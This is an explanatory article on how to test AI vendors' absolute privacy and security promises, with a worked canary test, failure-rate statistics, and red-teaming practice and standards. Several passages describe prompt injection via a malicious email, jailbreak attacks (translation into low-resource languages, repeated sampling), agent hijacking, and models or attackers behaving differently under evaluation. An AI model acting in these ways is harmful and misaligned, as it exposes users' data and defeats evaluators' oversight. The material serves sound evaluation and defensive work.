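# Testing AI Vendors' Claims of Perfect Privacy and Security

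## What AI vendors promise, and why an absolute promise is hard to support

Users of AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants send them text, called prompts. Prompts often contain things the users would not publish, such as contracts, source code, medical questions or a password pasted by mistake. The vendor selling the product has to persuade customers that this text is safe, and some vendors do so with absolute claims, meaning claims that a failure never happens, regardless of the attacker, the route or the period. Outsiders can check such a claim by adversarial probing, which means searching systematically, as an attacker would, for inputs, routes or conditions that make the system fail.

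Four kinds of claim matter here. The first is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and responses once the vendor has answered a request. The second is that the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose contents should stay unreadable even to the machine's operator. The third is that nobody can recover a model's training data, the text it learned from, by questioning or inspecting the finished model. Fourth, some vendors sell a product, or a filter to put in front of one, that they say blocks every attack.

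| Absolute claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The vendor never keeps prompts | A copy of one prompt that outlives its request |
| Hardware hides prompts from everyone, the operator included | An operator or intruder who reads one prompt inside the protected area |
| Nobody can recover training data from the model | One private training record that someone extracts from it |
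| The product stops every attack | One attack that reaches its goal |

A single word can change what a vendor has promised. In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the news site anoni.net explains that zero data retention (ZDR) means providers do not "routinely" store prompts and responses after processing. Keeping a copy in a crash report could be consistent with that wording, but it would break a promise to "never" store them.

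Claims about storage, hardware and training data mostly concern privacy, meaning who learns what, while claims to block attacks concern security, meaning who can control what the system does. The two overlap in practice because an attacker who gains control of a system can use it to obtain private information. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of a malicious email that causes an AI assistant summarising it to send the user's other emails to an outsider.

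Whether a product is private or secure also depends on who is attacking it. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a list of the attackers they are considering and each one's access, knowledge and resources. A chatbot that reveals nothing to a stranger on the internet may reveal everything to an employee who can log in to the server. In a bounded claim, the vendor states what it protects, from whom, under which conditions and for how long. An absolute claim has no such limits, so it covers every attacker.

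### One counterexample against any number of failed attacks

A promise that no attacker will ever succeed by any route covers every combination of attacker, route and time, so a single successful attack makes it false. A thousand failed attacks test only a thousand of those combinations, and the untested ones include methods that nobody has invented yet.

Programmers faced this problem long before AI. Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them, about 18 million billion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can only try a sample, which may leave out whole classes of critical cases.

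People usually quote Dijkstra's remark about testing without the rest of his argument. He argued that testing is hopeless as a way to show that a mechanism is correct as long as the tester treats it as a black box, feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. His solution was to examine the mechanism's internal structure and reason from that. Customers of a hosted AI service can rarely do this.

The remark does not hold for a function that accepts only a small, finite set of inputs, because trying every one of them amounts to a proof. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* traces this exception to Dijkstra's own notes. Possible text prompts are too numerous to test this way. The lower-case letters and the space alone make about 4 × 10^28 different strings of twenty characters, more than two trillion times the number of multiplications that Dijkstra thought too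 many to test, and real prompts can run to many thousands of characters.

Security claims are also hard to support because the failure that matters may lie in the future. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) shows that an observer can learn that a system is insecure by watching it fail, but no observation can establish that a system will avoid bad outcomes, since one without incidents may simply not have failed yet. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without trouble. Those years neither prove the password safe nor refute a critic who insists that somebody will guess it one day.

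Two sales pitches that sound alike differ in whether they can be refuted. "Our filter is enough to keep you safe" is a claim of sufficiency, and one successful attack on a customer who uses the filter refutes it. "Without our filter you are not safe" is a claim of necessity. To refute it, a critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks the filter, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley therefore calls claims of necessity unfalsifiable. The absolute promises in the table are claims of sufficiency, so observation can refute them but can never confirm them.

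A vendor can escape even that risk by keeping the terms vague. Herley's example is the condition "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so vague that no one can convincingly argue that a real case meets it. If a vendor answers every successful attack by calling it unrealistic, or by blaming the customer's settings, nothing can contradict the promise, and it tells the buyer nothing. Herley writes that no claim can be "immune to contradiction while making useful statements about experience". The remedy is to state beforehand which observation would count as failure. A bounded claim is therefore more useful to a buyer than an absolute one, though it sounds weaker. This argument does not depend on a theory of what makes a field scientific, a question on which Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity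 among security researchers.

In practice, refuting a promise also requires somebody to notice the failure. Herley explicitly assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account. But someone who copies a prompt leaves the original in place and the customer unaware, so a privacy promise can be false for years without anyone seeing a counterexample. Testers have to make the failure visible, for instance by planting fake credentials in prompts and watching for their use, as Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

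### What "perfect" can mean exactly

"Perfect" is a technical term in cryptography as well as a sales word. People once judged ciphers by intuition, experience and the failure of known attacks, according to the course chapter *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*. The mathematician Claude Shannon replaced these habits with a definition of perfect secrecy in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949).

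Before intercepting anything, an eavesdropper has some idea of how probable each possible message M is. Call this P(M). After seeing the encrypted text E, the eavesdropper can revise the estimate to P(M | E), the probability of M given E. Secrecy is perfect if

P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and every encrypted text E.

The interception then teaches the eavesdropper nothing about the content, however much time and computing power is available.

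Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys shared by sender and receiver. Key A turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and key B does the reverse. Suppose an eavesdropper thinks "yes" is 90 percent likely and intercepts a 0. Either message would have produced a 0 with probability one half, so by Bayes' rule the probability of "yes" is still 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9. The one-time pad, a cipher that encrypts each message with a new random key of the same length, also leaves the eavesdropper's estimate unchanged, for messages of any length.

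This statement covers every possible attacker, and it has been proved. Shannon showed that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages. The key must also be truly random, at least as long as the message, kept secret, and never reused. Soviet agencies reused keys in the 1940s, and American codebreakers in the Venona project later decrypted about 3,000 of their messages. The theorem was still true, but it no longer applied to the system the Soviet agencies were using.

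Its scope is also narrower than the word "perfect" suggests. Shannon noted that an eavesdropper still learns that somebody sent a message, unless the sender also transmits encrypted blanks when there is nothing to say. More important for AI, the theorem covers secrecy from someone who intercepts the message, not from its recipient, and an AI provider is a recipient. The provider's model ordinarily has to work on the readable prompt, so even when encryption protects the prompt in transit, customers of a hosted model must, as Rescorla stresses, trust the provider not to misuse what they send.

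### Promise, test and proof

A vendor can support a claim with a contract, test results or a proof. The engineering paper *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* lists what any of these must supply: a statement that someone can evaluate as true or false, objective evidence, and an argument that links the two and may include conditions and assumptions.

A contractual promise gives the customer someone to hold responsible. It may lead to compensation after a failure, and consumer law can require a vendor to have evidence for what it advertises. But a contract doesn't technically prevent the vendor from storing a prompt. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, calls zero data retention "a promise, not a control". McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts, and so has an interest in making this point, but the distinction is sound.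 A vendor can make the promise in good faith and still break it because of a forgotten logging setting or an intruder.

Tests provide evidence about how the system actually runs, including undocumented mistakes. This evidence covers only the attacks the testers tried, on the version they had, at the time. With a suitable procedure, testers can use statistics to calculate from a run of failed attacks an upper limit on how often attacks of that kind succeed. The limit is never zero, and it does not apply to other kinds of attack.

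A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, which no test of a large system can do. But it does not show that the assumptions are true. Herley's example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key. Its proof of security assumes that a certain computation is too hard for any attacker. If that is wrong, a successful attack will sooner or later expose the error. But if an assumption about what an attacker *can* do is too pessimistic, no observation will correct it. A proof also does not show that the product matches the design. In 1977, Donald Knuth warned readers to watch for bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it" (quoted in slides for a University of Washington software course, 2014).

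A careful vendor can use these supports together, since they have different weaknesses. It could prove a property of its encryption protocol, pay testers to attack the servers that run it, and accept liability for any problems that neither the proof nor the testing revealed.

### Why AI products are harder to vouch for

AI products share the problems of ordinary software described so far and add their own, starting with the input. Early research on attacking machine learning mostly studied image classifiers. The attacker could change each pixel only slightly, such as by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. The problem is less manageable with language models because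 any text might be an attack, so researchers struggle to define the limits of what the attacker may try. The usual aim of preventing "harmful" output also has no formal definition, so no one can prove mathematically that a model achieves it.

This affects the four kinds of claim unequally. Whether a product stopped "every attack" depends on what counts as an attack, whereas whether a particular prompt is stored on a disk is a matter of fact. Rando and colleagues also note a contrary view, that layered defences may be secure enough if they make failure improbable. That may well be right for many buyers, but it is a reason to state the probability of failure and the conditions, and doesn't justify a claim that failure will "never" happen.

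A language model also receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text. A conventional database program can keep its commands apart from the customer records it processes, but a language model asked to summarise a document may treat a sentence in that document as an instruction. Specialists call this prompt injection, and it is how the malicious email in Rescorla's example works. Rescorla judges that nobody yet knows how to secure such systems completely, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

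Many models also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and even their designers cannot reliably predict what a model will do with a new input that closely resembles its training examples. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has a 99 percent chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker with a script can try it ten thousand times.

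Claims about training data are hard to support because of how a model stores what it learns. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the model, until they hold what Rescorla describes as information about a large fraction of available human knowledge. The weights have no index that an engineer could use to look up which records left a trace. Such claims are also hard to phrase. Rando and colleagues point out that similar or identical passages may occur in many parts of a training set, and that developers rarely publish its exact contents. When a model reproduces a paragraph from a private letter, the source may be the letter or a web page that quoted it, and an outsider often cannot tell which.

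The company that makes the promise also does not always run the model. Aggregators such as OpenRouter accept requests through one interface and pass them on to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Who logs or reads a prompt then depends on the provider, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains. Dijkstra's notes contain a formula that applies here. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of about p^N. If five companies each keep their promise with 99 percent probability, independently of one another, the probability that all five do is about 95 percent.

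The product also keeps changing. Many influential models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights secret. Rando and colleagues note that developers update these models silently, so researchers may not know which version they are examining. The vendor can also change the filters that process text before and after the model. A product that withstood every attack in March may be a different system under the same name in April, so the March result can't be assumed to hold until someone repeats the test.

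## How to design a test of a vendor's claim and read its result

Much of a test's value depends on what the tester decides before the first attack. The tester restates the vendor's slogan as a bounded claim, chooses a threat model, lists the ways the claim could fail, and defines what will count as a failure. The tester then checks the method on cases with a known answer, probes the system, and reports the effort spent. The example here is an invented vendor, Larch, which sells access to a language model over the internet and promises on its website, "Your prompts are never stored."

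### From a slogan to a claim that can fail

Larch's slogan leaves open which product it covers. The company might run a free chat page, a paid interface for programmers and a file-upload service, each with its own logs. Customers may have to switch on a zero-retention setting themselves. "Stored" might or might not include a crash report. The tester puts these questions to Larch and turns the answers into one sentence:

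> From 1 to 30 September 2026, when a business customer sends text to Larch's chat endpoint with the zero-retention setting on, nobody except the customer has a readable copy of that text one hour after Larch answers.

An endpoint is the network address where a customer's software sends its requests. The hour allows for the temporary copy that the model needs while it works. If Larch will not agree to any such sentence, the tester can report that and skip the test.

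The threat model lists who might end up with a copy of the prompt: an employee who can open the logs, an intruder on Larch's servers, or a subcontractor that runs the model for Larch. It leaves out anyone who has taken over the customer's computer, because that person could read the prompt before Larch received it. It also describes the tester, here a paying customer who can't see inside Larch's systems. For a claim about blocking attacks, the threat model would also have to state how many attempts the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the defence.

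Many published tests skip this stage. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize studies for going straight from a vague word such as "safety" to a set of attacks and a table of success rates. They want testers to write down beforehand what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and under what conditions.

Next the tester lists the routes by which a copy of a prompt could survive.

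| Route | How a copy could outlive the request | What the tester would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | An engineer turns on detailed logging to find a fault and forgets to turn it off | Send prompts over many days |
| Crash report | The program fails midway and saves the contents of its memory | Send prompts likely to make a request fail |
| Abuse check | A filter flags a prompt and queues it for a human reviewer | Send harmless prompts that the filter is likely to flag |
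| Subcontractor | The company that runs the model keeps its own log | Find out which companies run the model and reach each of them |
| Backup | A nightly copy includes a temporary file | Search the backups, with Larch's permission |

An outside tester cannot search the vendor's backups, and the test report should say so. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, treats gaps in test coverage as findings.

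### What counts as failure

The tester in this example cannot see Larch's disks but can plant a canary, a unique secret whose later use shows that somebody read it. For each prompt, the tester creates a fake password to a server they control and puts it only in that prompt. The tester counts a failure if anyone tries the password more than an hour after Larch answers and before 30 November.

This criterion is narrower than the bounded claim, because a copy that nobody reads, or that somebody reads and ignores, doesn't set off an alarm. One use of a password would refute Larch's claim, but the absence of an alarm supports only the weaker statement that nobody used what the prompts contained.

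The tester should also decide in advance how to count awkward cases. Larch might run an automatic scanner that tries any password it finds in order to warn the customer, or someone might try a password after forty minutes. Once the results are in, a tester who dislikes Larch will be tempted to count both, and Larch will want to count neither. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends pre-registration, which means publishing the kinds of failure, the rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule before anyone uses the results to approve a product.

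A badly chosen criterion can make a product look worse than it is. Chouldechova's team examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier comparison of attacks. Models in that comparison had complied with 31 to 52 percent of the requests without any attack. Answering some of them, such as those for tips on using adult dating apps, would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' rules. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

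### Controls, and why "nothing found" can be uninformative

Suppose the tester sends 300 of these prompts in September, and by the end of November nobody has tried any of the passwords. This could mean that Larch kept no copies, but it could also mean that the alarm is broken or that the passwords look too fake for a thief to bother with.

The tester can distinguish between these explanations with a positive control, which is a case known to fail. The tester sets up a separate server that keeps every prompt, sends it 30 prompts containing fake passwords, and asks a colleague to go through the logs as an intruder would. If the colleague tries 24 of the passwords and the alarm registers all 24, the method catches about 80 percent of such leaks. If the alarm registers none, the lack of alarms from Larch is not evidence for its claim, because a server that kept everything gave the same result.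 The 80 percent is probably an overestimate, since the colleague was told to look through the logs and an employee at Larch would not be.

The test also needs a negative control, a case in which nothing should happen. The tester generates 50 more passwords and never sends them to anyone. If somebody tries one of these, either it leaked from the tester's side or someone guessed it, and an attempt to use one of the other 300 no longer shows that Larch leaked it.

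Kaur gives a formula for how much a clean result should change a buyer's mind. Let q₁ be the probability that the test finds a failure in an unsafe product, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable product. After a test that finds nothing, the odds that the product is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, this factor is 1/9. A buyer who thought "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely should now consider "safe" nine times as likely as "unsafe". If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 1 and the buyer has learned nothing, even though the attack succeeds nine times out of ten. The factor is also 1 if both are zero, as with a broken alarm.

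Measuring q₁ requires a positive control. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, which could serve as controls, but almost none report how often their tests succeed against these models. If the model under test behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, the rate measured on the control is too high for that model, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

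OWASP applies the same idea to AI systems that look up documents before answering. Before judging whether the model obeys a malicious instruction in a document, the tester should confirm that the system retrieved the document, because a model that never received the instruction can appear to have resisted it.

### Probing, and reporting the effort

The test should use the same product that customers use. OWASP asks for repeated runs with the same model version, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also wants testers to send attacks through the ordinary interface, so that the same filters apply. For Larch, this means using an ordinary business account that staff cannot recognise as a tester's, with the retention setting switched on. The tester sends ten prompts a day for thirty days, including some meant to crash the request or trip the abuse filter.

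"No failures found" could describe one afternoon of testing or six months of it, so the report has to state the number of trials, the dates, the product version, the testers' access, the hours and money they spent, and the routes they left untested. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

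### What zero failures in 300 trials still allows

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, the tester asks how high p could be before a clean run would become surprising, by convention before its probability drops below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

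p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 0 failures in 300 trials, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. If Larch handles a million prompts, this result is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures.

The "95 percent" in a 95 percent upper bound describes the method, not the probability that Larch is safe. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would find a failure. The bound also assumes that the test detects every failure. If it detects only 80 percent of them, 300 trials provide as much evidence as about 240 trials with perfect detection, and the bound rises from 1 percent to 1.25 percent.

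| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.01% |

Many published tests are at the top of this table. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 entries, so a perfect score on it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in a thousand would still get a perfect score 59 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 3,000 requests, or about 30,000 if the failure rate were one in ten thousand.

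Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless, and the arithmetic supports this. Several hundred trials without a failure are good evidence against a fairly high failure rate. A clean run of 520 trials multiplies the odds of a 0.5 percent failure rate, relative to a 1 percent rate, by nearly fourteen. For rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the same run multiplies the odds by only 1.3. A few hundred trials can therefore support a claim that a filter stops most attacks of a certain kind, but they provide almost no evidence about a rare failure with very serious consequences.

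### Attackers who try again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1 percent, this probability is 63 percent over 100 attempts and 95 percent over 300. By the rule of three, a filter that has stopped 300 separate attacks may still let through up to 1 percent of attacks, which would give an attacker who tries 100 times up to a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The formula also applies to ordinary use. If 1 percent of prompts leaked, a Larch customer who sent 100 prompts a day would have a 63 percent chance of at least one leak each day.

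Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that asking a model each question only once can miss harmful answers. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, and it refused all 50. They then sent each request 100 times with identical wording, using the software's default randomness setting. This time, every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase, and a stricter automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures do not carry over to current products, but the same problem applies to testing any model whose answers vary.

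Success rates from tests with different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Chouldechova's team cite a paper that reported 89 percent success for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The new attack could succeed on any of 392 answers per request, while the rival had only one. An attack that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A vendor who advertises a low attack success rate should therefore state how many attempts the attackers had.

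### When these formulas give the wrong answer

Both formulas assume independent trials, but Larch's prompts may not be independent. A leak caused by a forgotten log setting, for example, would affect every prompt sent while the setting was on. Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. The tester sent ten prompts a day, so m is 10 if each day is a cluster. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. If each day's prompts either all leak or all stay private, ρ is 1, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 percent. If a single setting governed the whole month, the tester would have good evidence about September but could not extend it to October.

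Clustering also affects tests by skilled attackers. Kaur insists that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. A second trial would need a different person to start afresh, with no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by entering such a campaign as n = 100.

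The retry formula also fails to account for differences between requests. Suppose an attack always works on one request in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1 percent, so the formula predicts that the attack will succeed on 63 percent of requests within 100 attempts. The actual figure stays at 1 percent however many times the attack is repeated. Real cases lie in between. When US government testers repeated attacks that tried to hijack AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. The formula would give 92 percent after three tries, so some of those attacks probably rarely work.

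When an attack's success rate varies between requests, testers can model the variation to predict the results of more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts have failed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on the model, the attack and the judge. With α = 0.4, if every attempt has failed for half the requests after 100 attempts, the same will be true for about a fifth after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The researchers also found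 that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at first but a higher one by the fifteenth attempt.

Another problem is that putting an *estimated* rate into the retry formula gives a biased answer, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows. In the extreme case, a tester who has seen no successes estimates p as zero and predicts that no number of attempts will ever succeed. It is safer to use the upper bound from the rule of three, or to make many more than k attempts and calculate what share of all possible groups of k contain a success.

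Even a correct failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. Larch's tester sent short passages of English text. If customers' long contracts pass through a different part of the system, 300 clean results are no evidence about the contracts. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots. On one measure of shared vocabulary, the test requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real questions. The test sets are therefore unlike ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

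Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately. If a failure occurs once in ten million ordinary prompts, an attacker who works out what triggers it can produce it every time. Testers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design against the particular defence they are testing. The US standards agency NIST reports that an upgraded version of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but that the success rate rose sharply when the agency's testers developed new attacks for the upgraded model.

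A person or program also has to decide whether each trial was a failure, and with thousands of answers it is usually a program. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates a harmful request into a language with little training text, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. When every answer without a typical refusal phrase counted as a success for the attack, the success rate was 96.0 percent. When another AI model judged the content of the answers, the rate was 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

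Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect of a judge's errors with a short equation:

measured rate = (share of real failures the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate)).

If two products both fail half the time and a judge grades 80 percent of each one's answers correctly, the measured failure rates can still be 60 and 46 percent, because the judge can make a different mix of false alarms and missed failures on each product. Rare failures are even harder to measure. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless answers, the measured rate will be about 2 percent, and nearly all of the flagged answers will be false alarms. Testers can estimate both kinds of error for each product separately by using controls and checking a sample by hand.

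Finally, the product may change after the test. An update on 1 October could accidentally switch Larch's logging back on. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers a worse case, in which an attacker with lasting access to the system does nothing until the evaluators have issued their certificate. Until then, the evaluators observe exactly what they would without an attacker, so better statistics cannot help. Singh compares this with cars whose software met emission limits only during inspections. In simulated banking tasks with an AI agent, such an attacker caused about two additional security violations in every four tasks after certification. Continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw the certificate, reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, although the agent also completed fewer tasks.

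### The complaint that red teaming has no standards

The industry usually calls adversarial probing of AI "red teaming", and critics object that the term has no agreed definition. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked in the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether it was a silver bullet or "security theater". *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, still found open questions about how to do it and what it can achieve.

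The AI chapter in DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". The organisers of the DEF CON hacker conference published the almanack, their first, with the University of Chicago in early February 2025, according to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025). The chapter's main contributor, Sven Cattell, had run a public exercise at the conference in which nearly 500 people looked for flaws in an AI model and 48 of them shared $7,850 in rewards. Goldman's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) attributes the title's verdict to Cattell, but his own text is more measured and is headed "We need to integrate and unify for security".

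Cattell's central point is that outsiders who provoke odd behaviour in a model often cannot tell whether it is a failure, because developers describe what their models are supposed to do in scattered and incomplete documents. Red teaming ought to look for problems that nobody has thought of, but vendors often use the name for running prepared evaluations and reporting the scores. No team can cover every use of a general-purpose model. Cattell therefore wants developers to state the intended uses and restrictions first, and to open disclosure programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. A report should contain statistical proof that a safeguard is too easy to break in a situation the developer meant to cover. On this view, AI security aims to make a break "expensive and short lived", not to guarantee that no attack will ever succeed.

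Standards have been slow to appear. In February 2026, announcing the next edition of the almanack, the University of Chicago (2026) still called global standards for AI red teaming "largely performative". A notice for a draft NIST guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation in general as "only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives advice on running evaluations but excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Bozdemir, who works for HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, was more hopeful in *DEF CON 33*, reporting after the 2025 conference that the discussion had moved from defining red teaming to making it repeatable.

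Testers who follow structured guides would meet most of Cattell's demands about scope and evidence. OWASP advises testers to define the objectives and scope, study the system, identify the threats, design attack scenarios, run them, assess the risks, and test again after any repairs. For AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text, testers should set minimum coverage before they start, including which parts of the system they will attack, how deeply, and with how many test cases. They should report how often an attack works, because a single pass or fail means little when a model's answers vary. They should also repeat the whole test regularly.

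The guide does not specify how much coverage is enough. It also lets a product pass if the testers judge the remaining harm acceptable given how likely the attack is. Two competent teams could therefore follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same product, but both would have to write down their scope and thresholds, so a reader could see why they disagreed.

### Wording a result after finding nothing

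"Larch does not store prompts" goes beyond the evidence in the invented test, since the tester never saw a disk. "No vulnerabilities found" is true but leaves out everything a reader needs to judge it. The tester could defend this sentence:

> Between 1 and 30 September 2026, testers sent 300 prompts, each containing a different fake password, to Larch's chat endpoint from a business account with zero retention switched on. By 30 November, nobody had tried any of the passwords. In a trial on a server that kept every prompt, the same method caught 24 of 30 leaks. We therefore estimate with 95 percent confidence that at most 1.25 percent of such prompts reached someone as likely to use the passwords as the reader in that trial. If the prompts sent on any one day either all reached such a person or all did not, the limit is about 10 percent. We did not test for copies that nobody used, and we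 did not test backups, file uploads or later versions of the product.

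## Planted secrets as a test of "zero data retention"

The Larch test is made up, but a team at the security company Dragos ran a similar one between July and November 2026. The team, led by chief research officer HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets to widely used AI services and recorded who tried to use the secrets. Moore reported breaches at three inference providers and cases in which companies ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. Whether a particular leak broke a promise depends on which company promised ZDR and what that promise covers.

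### What zero data retention covers

Without ZDR, an AI company usually keeps prompts for some time, and its staff or contractors may read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contained sensitive personal information. ZDR is a separate arrangement, mainly for businesses that connect their own software to a model.

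OpenAI's terms in 2025 were fairly typical. By default, the company kept business customers' prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs used to look for abuse. It kept ZDR customers' data out of those logs, but customers needed its approval to get ZDR. Some features did not qualify because they work by storing data, such as uploaded files and saved conversations. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scanned images for child sexual abuse material and kept suspected ones for human review. Anthropic likewise reserved the right to keep ZDR customers' data where the law required it or to combat misuse.

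A court tested the legal exception in May 2025. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI said the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business API customers without a ZDR agreement, but did not affect customers with ZDR because it stored no copies of their prompts. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

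If OpenAI's account is right, ZDR gave its customers what they had paid for, because the company could not preserve logs it never wrote. But the public has only OpenAI's word that it kept no such logs, and the episode does not rule out a future order requiring a provider to start recording.

### The path of a prompt

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a drafting app. Instead of running a model itself, the app's developer may send the contract to a router, a service such as OpenRouter that chooses among many providers. The router may pick a cheap seller that passes the request on again. Each company along the way decrypts the contract when it arrives. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos found that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and response.

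| Stop on the route | What it does with the prompt | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|
| App | Adds its own instructions and sends the request | Staff who can open the app's logs |
| Router | Chooses a provider and forwards the request | The router's staff |
| Reseller | Sells access to a model that someone else runs | The reseller, who may be one person at home |
| Inference provider | Runs the model | Engineers, abuse reviewers and security software |
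| Developer of the model | Receives the request if the provider forwards it instead of running the model itself | The developer's staff and security software |

An intruder at any of these stops can read what passes through it. The lawyer may know only about the first.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out that a ZDR setting binds only the company that receives the request. If the app's developer has a ZDR agreement with the router, the router still needs a matching commitment from whichever provider it chooses. OpenRouter therefore marks some endpoints as eligible for ZDR, and a customer can ask it to use only those. A second setting, off by default, excludes providers that may store data. A third excludes providers that train models on prompts but not those that only store them, so a customer who has switched off training might easily believe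 that nobody stores anything.

The makers of everyday software also depend on such chains. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* on 11 November that the inference provider Fireworks AI had disclosed its second security incident. The incident exposed customer data, including some users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. Many of those users had probably never heard of Fireworks. The exposure proves that an intruder could reach readable chats. It does not show whether Fireworks had kept them for longer than it had promised Notion, because an intruder could also get transcripts by copying requests as they arrive.

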